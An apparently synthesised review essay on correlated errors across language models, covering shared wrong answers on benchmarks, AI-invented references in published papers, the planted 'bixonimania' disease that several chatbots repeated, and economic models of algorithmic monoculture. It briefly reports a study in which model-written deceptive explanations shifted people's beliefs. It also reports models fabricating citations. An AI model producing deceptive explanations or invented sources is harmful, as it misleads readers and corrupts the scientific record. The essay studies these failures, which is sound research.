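Jo and colleagues leave the question open for HELM, where a single scale of ability describes the models well but the models may be too similar to reveal a monoculture. They do find a monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors. The models there formed two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor specialization in particular subjects explained. The clusters seemed to follow the models' developers and families, so some of the agreement seems to come from shared origins.

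Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether they could predict which pairs among 38 models would share more wrong answers than a baseline. For each pair, they set the baseline by using the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong option was to be chosen. This is fairer than assuming that every wrong option is equally likely.

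The study predicted shared errors from how well two models' replies to unrelated chat prompts compressed together. File compression saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Pairs whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but there should be none if tempting options fully explained the shared errors. The method can't detect errors that all 38 models share, because those become part of the baseline.

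### From multiple choice to reading

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and other short answers, not from models reading papers. A model can be wrong in only three ways on a four-option question, but a summary can be wrong in many more, so two models might both misread a paper without making the same mistake. They might also both leave out the same point, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. Jo and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what a suitable null model for free text would be.

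Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied highlighting, a task closer to reading. They took 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each by importance. They kept the top fifth of each ranking, or 14 sentences in a typical document of 70. Two human readers had about 4 of their 14 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, had almost 9.

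Some of this overlap arises because both people and models favour sentences of a certain length or position. With that part removed, the two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more. Most pairs of models were less alike than this, but the median pair still had 2.3 times as much excess agreement as two readers. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as people did. Newer models in the study were more alike than older ones, but they were also more often large commercial models, so the effects of age and size are hard to separate.

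The comparison has some weaknesses. The models all had the same instructions, while the readers had none. When the researchers asked a model to predict what readers would highlight, rather than to choose what was important, its choices changed considerably. The method also kept each model's top choices, but took a random selection from readers who had highlighted more than a fifth of the document. When the models' choices were also selected at random, the gap separating GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from the human readers halved. Both authors work for Glasp, a company that makes highlighting software.

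There is also no right answer about which sentences are important, so the study measures shared attention rather than shared error. But attention affects what a summary leaves out. If several models rank the sentence about kidney disease below the same fourteen others, all their summaries may omit it. A group of ten human readers is more likely to include someone who highlighted it.

At least one recent comparison found that the best models differ from each other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated on 62 tasks. Eight of the models tended to deviate most on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini, the two that deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the rest. A reader who used both on these tasks would have had two nearly independent opinions. Similarity depends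 on the task and the pair of models, so a figure from one test may not apply to summaries of clinical trials.

### Why might models make the same mistakes?

Spiro suggests that overlapping training data is one cause, since developers all draw on large parts of the public internet. If hundreds of web pages misdescribe a trial, several models could learn the same error from them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test because companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on. In the highlighting study, models from different countries agreed slightly more than models from the same country. Nakayashiki and Watanabe treat this as evidence against the explanation, but it is weak evidence because developers in different countries can use the same web pages.

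Developers also train models on the output of other models, which could pass on errors directly. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. They then looked at questions that the small model got right but the large model got wrong even when trained on the correct answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the large model got 42% of these questions right, so it had apparently learned something from the small model. Mistakes could presumably spread the same way, though the experiment didn't measure whether the two models' errors became more alike.

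Two models in Kim and colleagues' data appear to share an undisclosed origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Separate training on similar web pages could hardly produce that much agreement, but the data don't show whether one model was trained on the other, both came from the same base model, or the leaderboard's records contain an error.

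Another possible cause is that companies use similar feedback to train their models. If people's ratings do encourage overgeneralization, they may do so at every company that trains on them. Goel and colleagues found that the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their mistakes was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because instruction training involves more than people's ratings.

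Models might also come to represent information in similar ways internally. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that found more capable models have more similar internal representations. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, errors made by the probes, which read models' internal activity, were at least as correlated as errors in the models' written answers, so the similarity isn't just in how models phrase their replies. But claims that are hard to classify could produce the same correlation even if the models represented them differently. Using a different architecture may not help much either, since Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, might not add enough diversity.

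Finally, some of the similarity may come from accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may prefer them. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model can rule out Perth and Darwin and still choose Sydney. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models look similar, because the test would count their shared correct answers as shared errors. In the study of rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the key, but removing them made little difference. If better models do converge on the most plausible mistakes, models built with different data and designs could still be misled by the same papers.

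## Have model errors reached readers and the scientific literature?

A mistake that every model makes harms a research community only if people believe it or write it into papers. Few scientists record what they thought before and after asking a chatbot, so their beliefs are hard to observe. Forecasting websites are an exception because they store every past forecast and eventually show whose were right.

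### Did forecasters move toward the models?

Spiro, who found that three models' forecasting errors were highly correlated, also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. For each of 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

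On average, the crowd moved toward the answers that the models gave when Spiro asked them in 2025 (r = 0.20). But this could happen without anyone consulting a model. Suppose the crowd gave an event a 30% chance in October, the models gave it 80%, and it eventually happened. As news came in, the crowd would have moved up toward 100%, and therefore toward the models, even if ChatGPT had never existed. Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

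change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

β₁, which measures movement toward the truth, was 0.061 and clearly above zero. β₂, which measures any further movement toward the models, was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), so the data are compatible with the models having no influence.

For every ten points by which the models disagreed with the crowd, the crowd moved about 0.2 points toward them, give or take half a point. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It does rule out a large effect, since even at the top of the interval the crowd would move less than a tenth of the way to the models' forecast.

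On 1 February 2023, ChatGPT was two months old, and the three models in the study did not yet exist. At most, forecasters could have consulted an earlier model with similar biases. The result therefore provides little evidence about what people have absorbed from models since.

Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, because the mean squared error of the crowd's forecasts was 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161). The site reports the median forecast, so a few people copying a chatbot would hardly have changed it.

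In a third study, Spiro tested whether people's errors had come to follow the same pattern as the models'. Spiro sorted 259 questions into five topics and calculated how far the models and the crowd were too high or too low on each topic. On questions settled before November 2022, the patterns were already very similar (r = 0.87). For technology, both the crowd and the models were about 25 points too high. On questions settled later, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models picked up these biases from what people had written, rather than passing them on to people.

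That is plausible, but five topics are too few to establish it. Technology had only sixteen questions in the earlier period, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.55. The same outcomes also determine whether the crowd and the models were wrong, so chance can make their errors look alike. If an unusual number of promising technologies failed to arrive, both would look too optimistic. Spiro compares both periods with a single pattern for the models, and three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier period. Chance therefore affects the models' pattern and the crowd's earlier errors in more similar ways than it affects the models' pattern and the crowd's later errors, which could explain part of the fall from 0.87 to −0.28.

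If the models did inherit human biases, their influence would be hard to detect in this way. A forecaster who is too optimistic about technology won't move toward a model whose answers are equally optimistic, because the forecaster already holds that view. The harm would be that the forecaster stays too optimistic, when talking to a sceptical colleague might have changed their mind.

Experiments can show influence more directly. In a study by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), which Spiro cites, language-model assistants made human forecasters more accurate, so people who consult a model don't simply absorb its faults. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations written by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Neither experiment tested how people read research. An equivalent experiment for the blood-pressure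 trial would give half of a group the report and the other half a model's summary, then ask everyone which patients the drug helps. The researchers would need to compare the wrong answers as well as count them, because a summary could reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones identical.

### Invented references

Invented references in published papers provide a different kind of evidence. When people ask a language model for sources, it sometimes makes them up, combining a plausible title with plausible authors and a real journal. This differs from misreading a real study, but it is much easier to count than an overbroad claim because a reference either exists or doesn't. Each invented reference in a published paper also shows that an author passed on something without checking it.

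Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections hold preprints, manuscripts that authors post online without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and they sampled one in ten of these.

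Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large publication databases, then in Google Scholar if neither had a match. Some real references always fail such a search, because software garbles the title or the source is obscure. The researchers therefore measured how many references went unmatched before language models came into wide use and treated the later excess as invented. They did not try to identify which individual references were invented.

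By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. This was about 12,700 invented references a month, almost two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932.

AI-invented references are numerous but make up only about one in 370 references in PubMed Central. In medical writing, about one quotation in six misstates its source, according to Baethge and Jergas. Misdescription of real papers is therefore some sixty times as common as invented references, although some of it may now come from models too.

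The invented references are also spread across many papers, usually with only a few in each. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported on a medical journal article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist, but such papers are unusual. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the invented references appear in papers that otherwise look normal, which makes it harder to blame the problem on a few frauds.

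Audits of single fields have found the same rise by checking suspicious references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. These counts are lower bounds because the audit covered only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, and all 14 were among the most recent papers it examined.

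In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on machine learning and computer security. From 2020 to 2024, about 0.9% of papers each year contained a reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. In 2025 the figure was 1.6%, so the normal rate before ChatGPT was already more than half the 2025 rate.

#### Is AI the cause?

The timing alone doesn't prove that language models are responsible. Scientists also submitted far more papers in these years, many by newcomers. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, and inexperienced authors may make more mistakes of every kind. The search could also miss a very recent source because the databases have not yet added it.

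Beyond the timing, Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched references are more common in fields where authors' wording suggests heavy use of AI (r = 0.44 across arXiv's subfields), and in individual papers with such wording. The kind of error also points to AI. A careless person typically gets a year or page number wrong, and seldom makes up an entire article. All 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested made up articles when asked for references in computer science, at rates from 14% to 95%. Together, these findings are strong evidence that models caused most of the rise, although nobody can tell from a single invented reference where it came from.

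The causes of the later acceleration are less certain. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI research assistants that compile whole bibliographies caused it. Xu and colleagues attribute the jump in 2025 to similar tools but acknowledge that their data don't establish this.

#### Who lets them through?

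In Xu and colleagues' survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted that they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. An author who does this can't notice a mistake in the model's account of a paper, whether or not the paper exists.

Moderators and peer reviewers rarely catch these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in manuscripts sent to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and 85% of those references were still there. If peer reviewers usually miss references to papers that don't exist, they probably also miss most overbroad claims that cite real ones.

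### Does the same invention appear twice?

These audits show that unchecked model output is entering the literature, but not that authors are making the same mistakes. If every invented reference is different, a reader who compares several papers on a topic will see that only one of them cites the nonexistent article.

Most invented references seem to vary between models and between repeated queries. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* compared ten models and found that 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real publication, versus 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. Models therefore converge mainly on papers that exist. Xu and colleagues likewise found that real references were more likely than invented ones to reappear when they asked the same model again. By contrast, ChatGPT missed a paper's retraction in all thirty of its assessments of that paper.

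Some false references recur, but often for reasons unrelated to AI. The most repeated one in Xu and colleagues' data gives the wrong title for AugMix, a real machine-learning paper, and appears in 16 papers at three conferences. They traced it to a likely source, the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers, which supplied the wrong title. Their ten most repeated false references account for 48 of the 739 they found.

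In an older case that spread much further, *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traced nearly 400 citations to an article that never existed. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) blames its spread on sloppy writing and quality control, and possibly a software bug. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes another non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and stresses that such references predate language models. Many people trust the same formatting template or cite button, so an error in one can spread without authors copying from each other.

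#### An article that Ben Williamson never wrote

At least one recurring citation of a nonexistent article seems to come from AI. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to him. He explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) that no such article exists. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that the citation has since appeared in multiple places.

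Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a follow-up study of this reference. The study argues that fabricated citations are predictable because models assemble them from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Williamson has written a good deal about data in education, so a model asked for a source on the subject may often produce Williamson's name and the same obvious title. Two authors working independently could then receive the same fabricated citation.

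They could also have copied it from someone else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to help identify copying, and volume and page numbers could help here. These should match from paper to paper if authors copied the reference, but often differ if a model generated it afresh each time. The study drew on 137 papers, and nearly 30% of the cases were duplicates, which would fit a mixture of copying and fresh generation.

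Invented references are easier to copy once they enter a database. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar had an entry for a non-existent 2024 paper on attacking language models, which at least two papers cite. An author who looked up the paper to check that it was real would have found that entry. Zhao and colleagues also report rapid growth since 2024 in references that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them.

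In their audit, they counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. That is sensible for obscure books and reports, which may exist only on paper. But an invented reference would also pass once enough papers had cited it, and Williamson's article might well have passed. Checks that rely on agreement among papers miss shared errors, so the audit can estimate how many invented references there are, but not how many of them are shared.

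### Bixonimania

Two well-documented cases show how a false idea, rather than a false reference, can spread between papers and models. In the first, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition in early 2024 to see whether language models would filter it out. They called it bixonimania and said it came from exposure to blue light. They planted it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

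Anyone who read the preprints carefully would have known they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that "this entire paper is made up". The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) was more convincing. It describes a randomized trial in which fifty people received either twelve hours of blue light a day or no deliberate exposure. A physicist might have noticed that the wavelengths it gives, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red, not blue. But most of the jokes were in the full text, so someone who read only the abstract would have missed them.

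By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the made-up disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which can lead a chatbot to assume it exists, but others came from questions about symptoms alone. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out, a point few ordinary users would have reached.

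The withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) shows that this preprint went online on 6 May, after the chatbots gave their answers in April, so they must have relied on the blog posts or the other preprint. They had probably found these pages by searching the web rather than learned about the disease in training, because companies usually take months to train and release a model. Three rival products gave the same false answer because they had the same few pages to go on. Asking a second chatbot was like asking another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's doctors, who all read the same faulty pregnancy test.

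Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the fake bixonimania preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light, according to the nursing website article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The description matches Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes published that November. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the paper mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition, and that a mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease look more real to language models.

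She takes the citation as a sign that researchers rely on AI without reading their sources. That may be right, but authors can also find a preprint through an ordinary search and cite it after reading only the abstract, as people have long done with real papers. Her claim that the journal article in turn influenced the chatbots is also an interpretation, because she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after it appeared. The case does show that a handful of web pages can lead several models to repeat the same false claim, and that a journal's reviewers can miss the error.

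The preprint server withdrew the paper only on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper's text had included an admission of the fabrication since it was posted.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

The second case began by accident and involves models' training. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but is nonsense. According to Gizmodo, two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* were printed in columns, and the software later used to digitize them read straight across the page, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

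Decades later, the phrase turned up in new research. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym pointed it out on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with the phrase, most with authors from Iran. Magazinov was the first to suggest that the phrase came from a badly scanned article.

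ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so it cannot have put the phrase into these early papers. The phrase may have come from a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Authors could therefore have made the same mistake without reading one another's work or the old papers.

Language models have also picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) calls it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. More than one company's models have produced it. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so too, possibly because many developers train on the same free archive of web pages. This is the clearest example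 so far of rival models making the same error, probably because they learned it from shared training data.

The phrase is also difficult to remove, because an error learned in training stays in the model until the developer changes the model. Snoswell and colleagues point out, in a passage reprinted by Information for Practice, that many developers won't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't easily find where an error came from. A developer could filter out every text that contains the phrase, but that would also remove articles explaining that it is nonsense. Bixonimania should be easier to fix, at least in chatbots that search the web, because they will stop finding the preprints once the server takes them down.

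Both errors were absurd, which is why scientists noticed them. The phrase has no correct use, so one search finds every paper that contains it. An overbroad claim about the blood-pressure drug would have no such obvious sign of error, so we can't estimate from these two cases how many ordinary errors there are.

### Narrower reading and wrong reading

The biggest studies of AI's effect on science measure what scientists pay attention to, not whether model errors have reached the literature. Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which *Nature* published in January 2026, linked AI use to a narrower range of topics. This doesn't show that AI is making science less reliable, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that, because the range of topics a field covers doesn't determine how accurately it describes them. A hundred groups that all study one drug could each describe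 its trial correctly, and they might notice a misreading sooner because more of them would know the paper.

The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, because it covers many other kinds of AI tools as well. The narrow focus may have come before the use of AI, if researchers take up AI because they already work on popular topics with plenty of data.

Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence that language models affect what scientists cite. They examined the real references in papers that also contained invented ones, since a model probably suggested some of the real ones too. These references went to productive and highly cited authors more often than those in other papers with the same field, date and number of references. Models had already favoured famous papers in laboratory tests, and this result suggests that the bias has reached published work. It pushes many authors'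 reading lists in the same direction, so it is a shared bias, unlike the invented references.

Inexperience is another possible explanation. Less experienced researchers tended to write these papers, and newcomers may cite famous people because those are the names they know. Zhao and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Comparing the same researchers' reference lists before and after they began to use AI would be more convincing.

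Even if confirmed, a preference for famous authors would show only which papers people cite, not whether they describe them correctly. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare many claims with their sources, as Chen and colleagues did when they traced distortions from one paper to the next. Such a comparison could test whether papers with signs of heavy AI use misdescribe their sources more often than others, and whether those papers make the same mistakes about the same source. The second question matters more for error correction but is harder to answer. Zhao and colleagues think that real references are misused more often than references are invented, but they note that reliable methods for detecting misuse are still being developed.

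## How can a tool that helps each reader harm the group?

In the example of 1,000 readers, the summary made each person more accurate, so nobody had a reason to give it up, even though it made the group's average worse. Researchers might keep using language models that spread shared errors for the same reason. Economists and computer scientists have studied this conflict between individual and group benefit mostly in hiring, where employers choose between their own judgement and a shared algorithm.

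### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The firms' human evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

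Suppose there are three candidates. One is outstanding and worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and the other two are worth so little that we can count them as zero. For the mistakes, we can use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the outstanding candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect to gain:

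| This firm uses | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| The algorithm | 46.3 | 43.8 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 43.8 each, less than the 44.2 each would get if neither used it. Their combined total is highest, at 89.4, when only one firm uses it.

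The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When the algorithm ranks someone else first instead of the outstanding candidate, the first firm hires that person. The algorithm's next choice is the outstanding candidate 69% of the time, whereas a human evaluator who looked afresh at the two remaining candidates would choose correctly 73% of the time. The evaluator is less accurate overall, but the algorithm has already misranked this group. The firms adopt the algorithm anyway because they don't know who will hire first, and it helps the first firm more than it hurts the second.

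Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it. Here the shared algorithm does harm in ordinary conditions, whereas worries about monoculture usually concern rare disasters.

The harm in this example is small and requires an algorithm that is only slightly better than people. Both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the outstanding candidate first between about 59% and 62% of the time. If it is more accurate than that, the firms gain more by sharing it than by both using their evaluators. The losses are also modest in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one, three firms choosing from four candidates get about 0.551 each with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the total falls by about 4%. But they show that if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it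 gains, a shared algorithm can turn an overall profit into a loss.

### When the result holds

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt to their collective cost, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list. This means that a firm hiring second would rather have a fresh ranking than share its competitor's.
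- A firm hiring second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions. A model in which evaluators see each candidate's true value plus a random error also meets them if there are three candidates and the errors follow a normal or Laplace distribution.

Whether independence helps depends on the kind of error. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, the second choice on a shared list is as good as a fresh choice from the remaining candidates, so sharing does no harm. With Laplace errors and fifteen candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the second firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

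*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited: with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms that each pursue their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total value. The paper calls this reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half. The guarantee assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as sources become more biased, and disappears if there is no limit on the bias. A language model that regularly ranked an overbroad account of a trial above the correct one would break the second assumption.

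### From candidates to findings

We can apply the model to research by treating the candidates as findings that deserve attention or flaws that someone should check. A candidate whom every firm rejects then corresponds to a finding or flaw that every reader misses.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls rejection by every decision-maker a "systemic failure". It divides the rate of such failures by the rate expected if the decision-makers failed independently. Suppose three reading tools each miss the limits on a trial's patients in 20% of papers. If their errors were independent, all three would miss them in 0.8% of papers. If all three miss them in 4%, the ratio is 5. Like the simpler measures of agreement between models, this ratio rises when some papers are hard for every tool.

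In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The researchers expected a similar effect when developers built different systems on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks. The results were mixed and depended on how they adapted the model. Retraining the whole model led to fewer shared failures than adding a simple classifier on top. The models were small by today's standards, but the results suggest that two research tools built on the same language model won't necessarily overlook the same flaws.

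Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two causes of a "shared blind spot". Sometimes a model fails because of chance in how it was trained, and retraining it on the same data may fix the problem. At other times, the data lack the necessary information. If a certain kind of case occurs once in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand cases will contain none about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then fail on such cases. Someone who consults several of these models may think they have had several chances at a right answer when they have had only one. Similarly, if the kidney disease in the blood-pressure trial appears only in the full report, models that read only the abstract will not find it, however many are consulted.

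The analogy with hiring fails because only one firm can hire the outstanding candidate, whereas everyone can use the result when one reader finds a flaw and publishes it.

This difference makes duplicated effort more harmful in reading than in hiring. Suppose a paper has three suspicious features, only one of which is a real flaw, and each of two readers has time to check one. If they choose independently and are as accurate as the human evaluators, at least one of them will find the flaw 82% of the time. If both use a model as accurate as the hiring algorithm, they will check the same feature and find the flaw only 60% of the time. The second reader repeats the first reader's check, whereas the second firm has to move on to another candidate. The model's first guess would have to be right 82% of the time to match the two independent readers.

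The readers could avoid the duplication, and find the flaw 88% of the time, by agreeing that one of them will check the model's second suggestion. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) similarly finds that the total benefit can rise greatly when employers plan around a shared ranking instead of just following it. Such an agreement is feasible within a laboratory, but much harder among thousands of readers who don't know one another or what the others have asked.

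### When a shared evaluation helps

Monoculture can also benefit the people being evaluated. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the hiring model to many firms and lets applicants choose among their offers. If all firms use the same score for each applicant, someone with a high score gets offers from every firm and can take their favourite, whereas if each firm makes its own assessment, that person may get an offer only from a firm they like less. So when firms share an algorithm, applicants on average end up at firms they like better.

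Sharing an algorithm also does not increase the number of people whom every firm rejects. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 will go without a job either way. But a shared algorithm is more likely to leave out people whom the firms would have hired if they had known everyone's true ability.

Independent assessment can be far better for the firms than a shared algorithm. Each applicant receives many scores and gets a job if the highest is above the hiring threshold. With enough firms, this highest score becomes a reliable guide to ability, whereas a shared algorithm makes the same errors however many firms use it. Peng and Garg prove that independent assessment lets the firms as a group come close to hiring only the best applicants, even if each firm's assessment is much less accurate than the shared algorithm. The proof requires large errors to be rare enough that the highest score doesn't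 just reflect one lucky mistake.

The result about rejection doesn't carry over to research. It depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that when one person misses out, another gets the place. The number of flaws a community notices isn't fixed. If every summary leaves out the kidney disease, readers may miss it without noticing another flaw in its place. The benefit to applicants has no obvious counterpart either, since findings have no preference about who reads them.

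The result for firms is more relevant, because a flaw may be found if just one of many independent readers is suspicious enough. But with enough readers, someone will also suspect a sound paper. In Peng and Garg's model, firms have a higher bar when applicants have many independent chances to clear it. A research community similarly needs a way to sort good objections from bad ones.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the original hiring model. They reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out, partly because the number of jobs is fixed. They find the loss of information a more serious objection when the shared algorithm is only about as good as each alternative. A single system that combined all the alternatives could in principle do at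 least as well as using them separately, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one.

### An AI that learns from the people it informs

In the hiring models, the algorithm's accuracy is fixed, but a language model learns from what people write, some of whom will have learned from an earlier version of the model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They extend the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to.

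Everyone starts with one piece of evidence, and no more arrives later. In each round, an AI updates its summary of what people believe, and people take the summary into account:

new summary = r × old summary + (1 − r) × weighted average of current beliefs

new belief = (1 − b) × weighted average of colleagues' beliefs + b × summary

b is how much a person relies on the AI, and r is the AI's inertia, so an AI with a low r updates quickly. (The paper writes inertia as rho, which is unrelated to error correlation.) The weights in the first equation are the training weights, which set how much each person's beliefs count in the AI's summary.

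Under the paper's assumptions, everyone eventually agrees. The ideal consensus is the plain average of all the starting beliefs, because everyone's evidence is equally good. The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and this ideal. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the gap with and without the AI. The AI improves learning if it makes the gap smaller.

Their simplest case has two groups. Suppose 200 cardiologists initially estimate, on average, that the blood-pressure drug helps 70% of patients, and 100 kidney specialists estimate 40%. The ideal consensus is 60%. But people are four times as likely to be connected to someone in their own specialty as to someone in the other. Cardiologists therefore give eight-ninths of their attention to other cardiologists, while kidney specialists give two-thirds of theirs to each other. As a result, cardiologists are two-thirds of the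 population but have three-quarters of the influence. The consensus without AI is 62.5%, a learning gap of 2.5 points.

The paper's formula gives these learning gaps with an AI, where r is 0.2 for fast updating and 0.8 for slow updating:

| Reliance on the AI | Training weight on cardiologists | Gap, fast updating | Gap, slow updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 20% | 67% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Cardiologists 10%, kidney specialists 80% | 67% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
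| Everyone 20% | 90% | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Everyone 20% | 40% | 1.3 | 3.8 |

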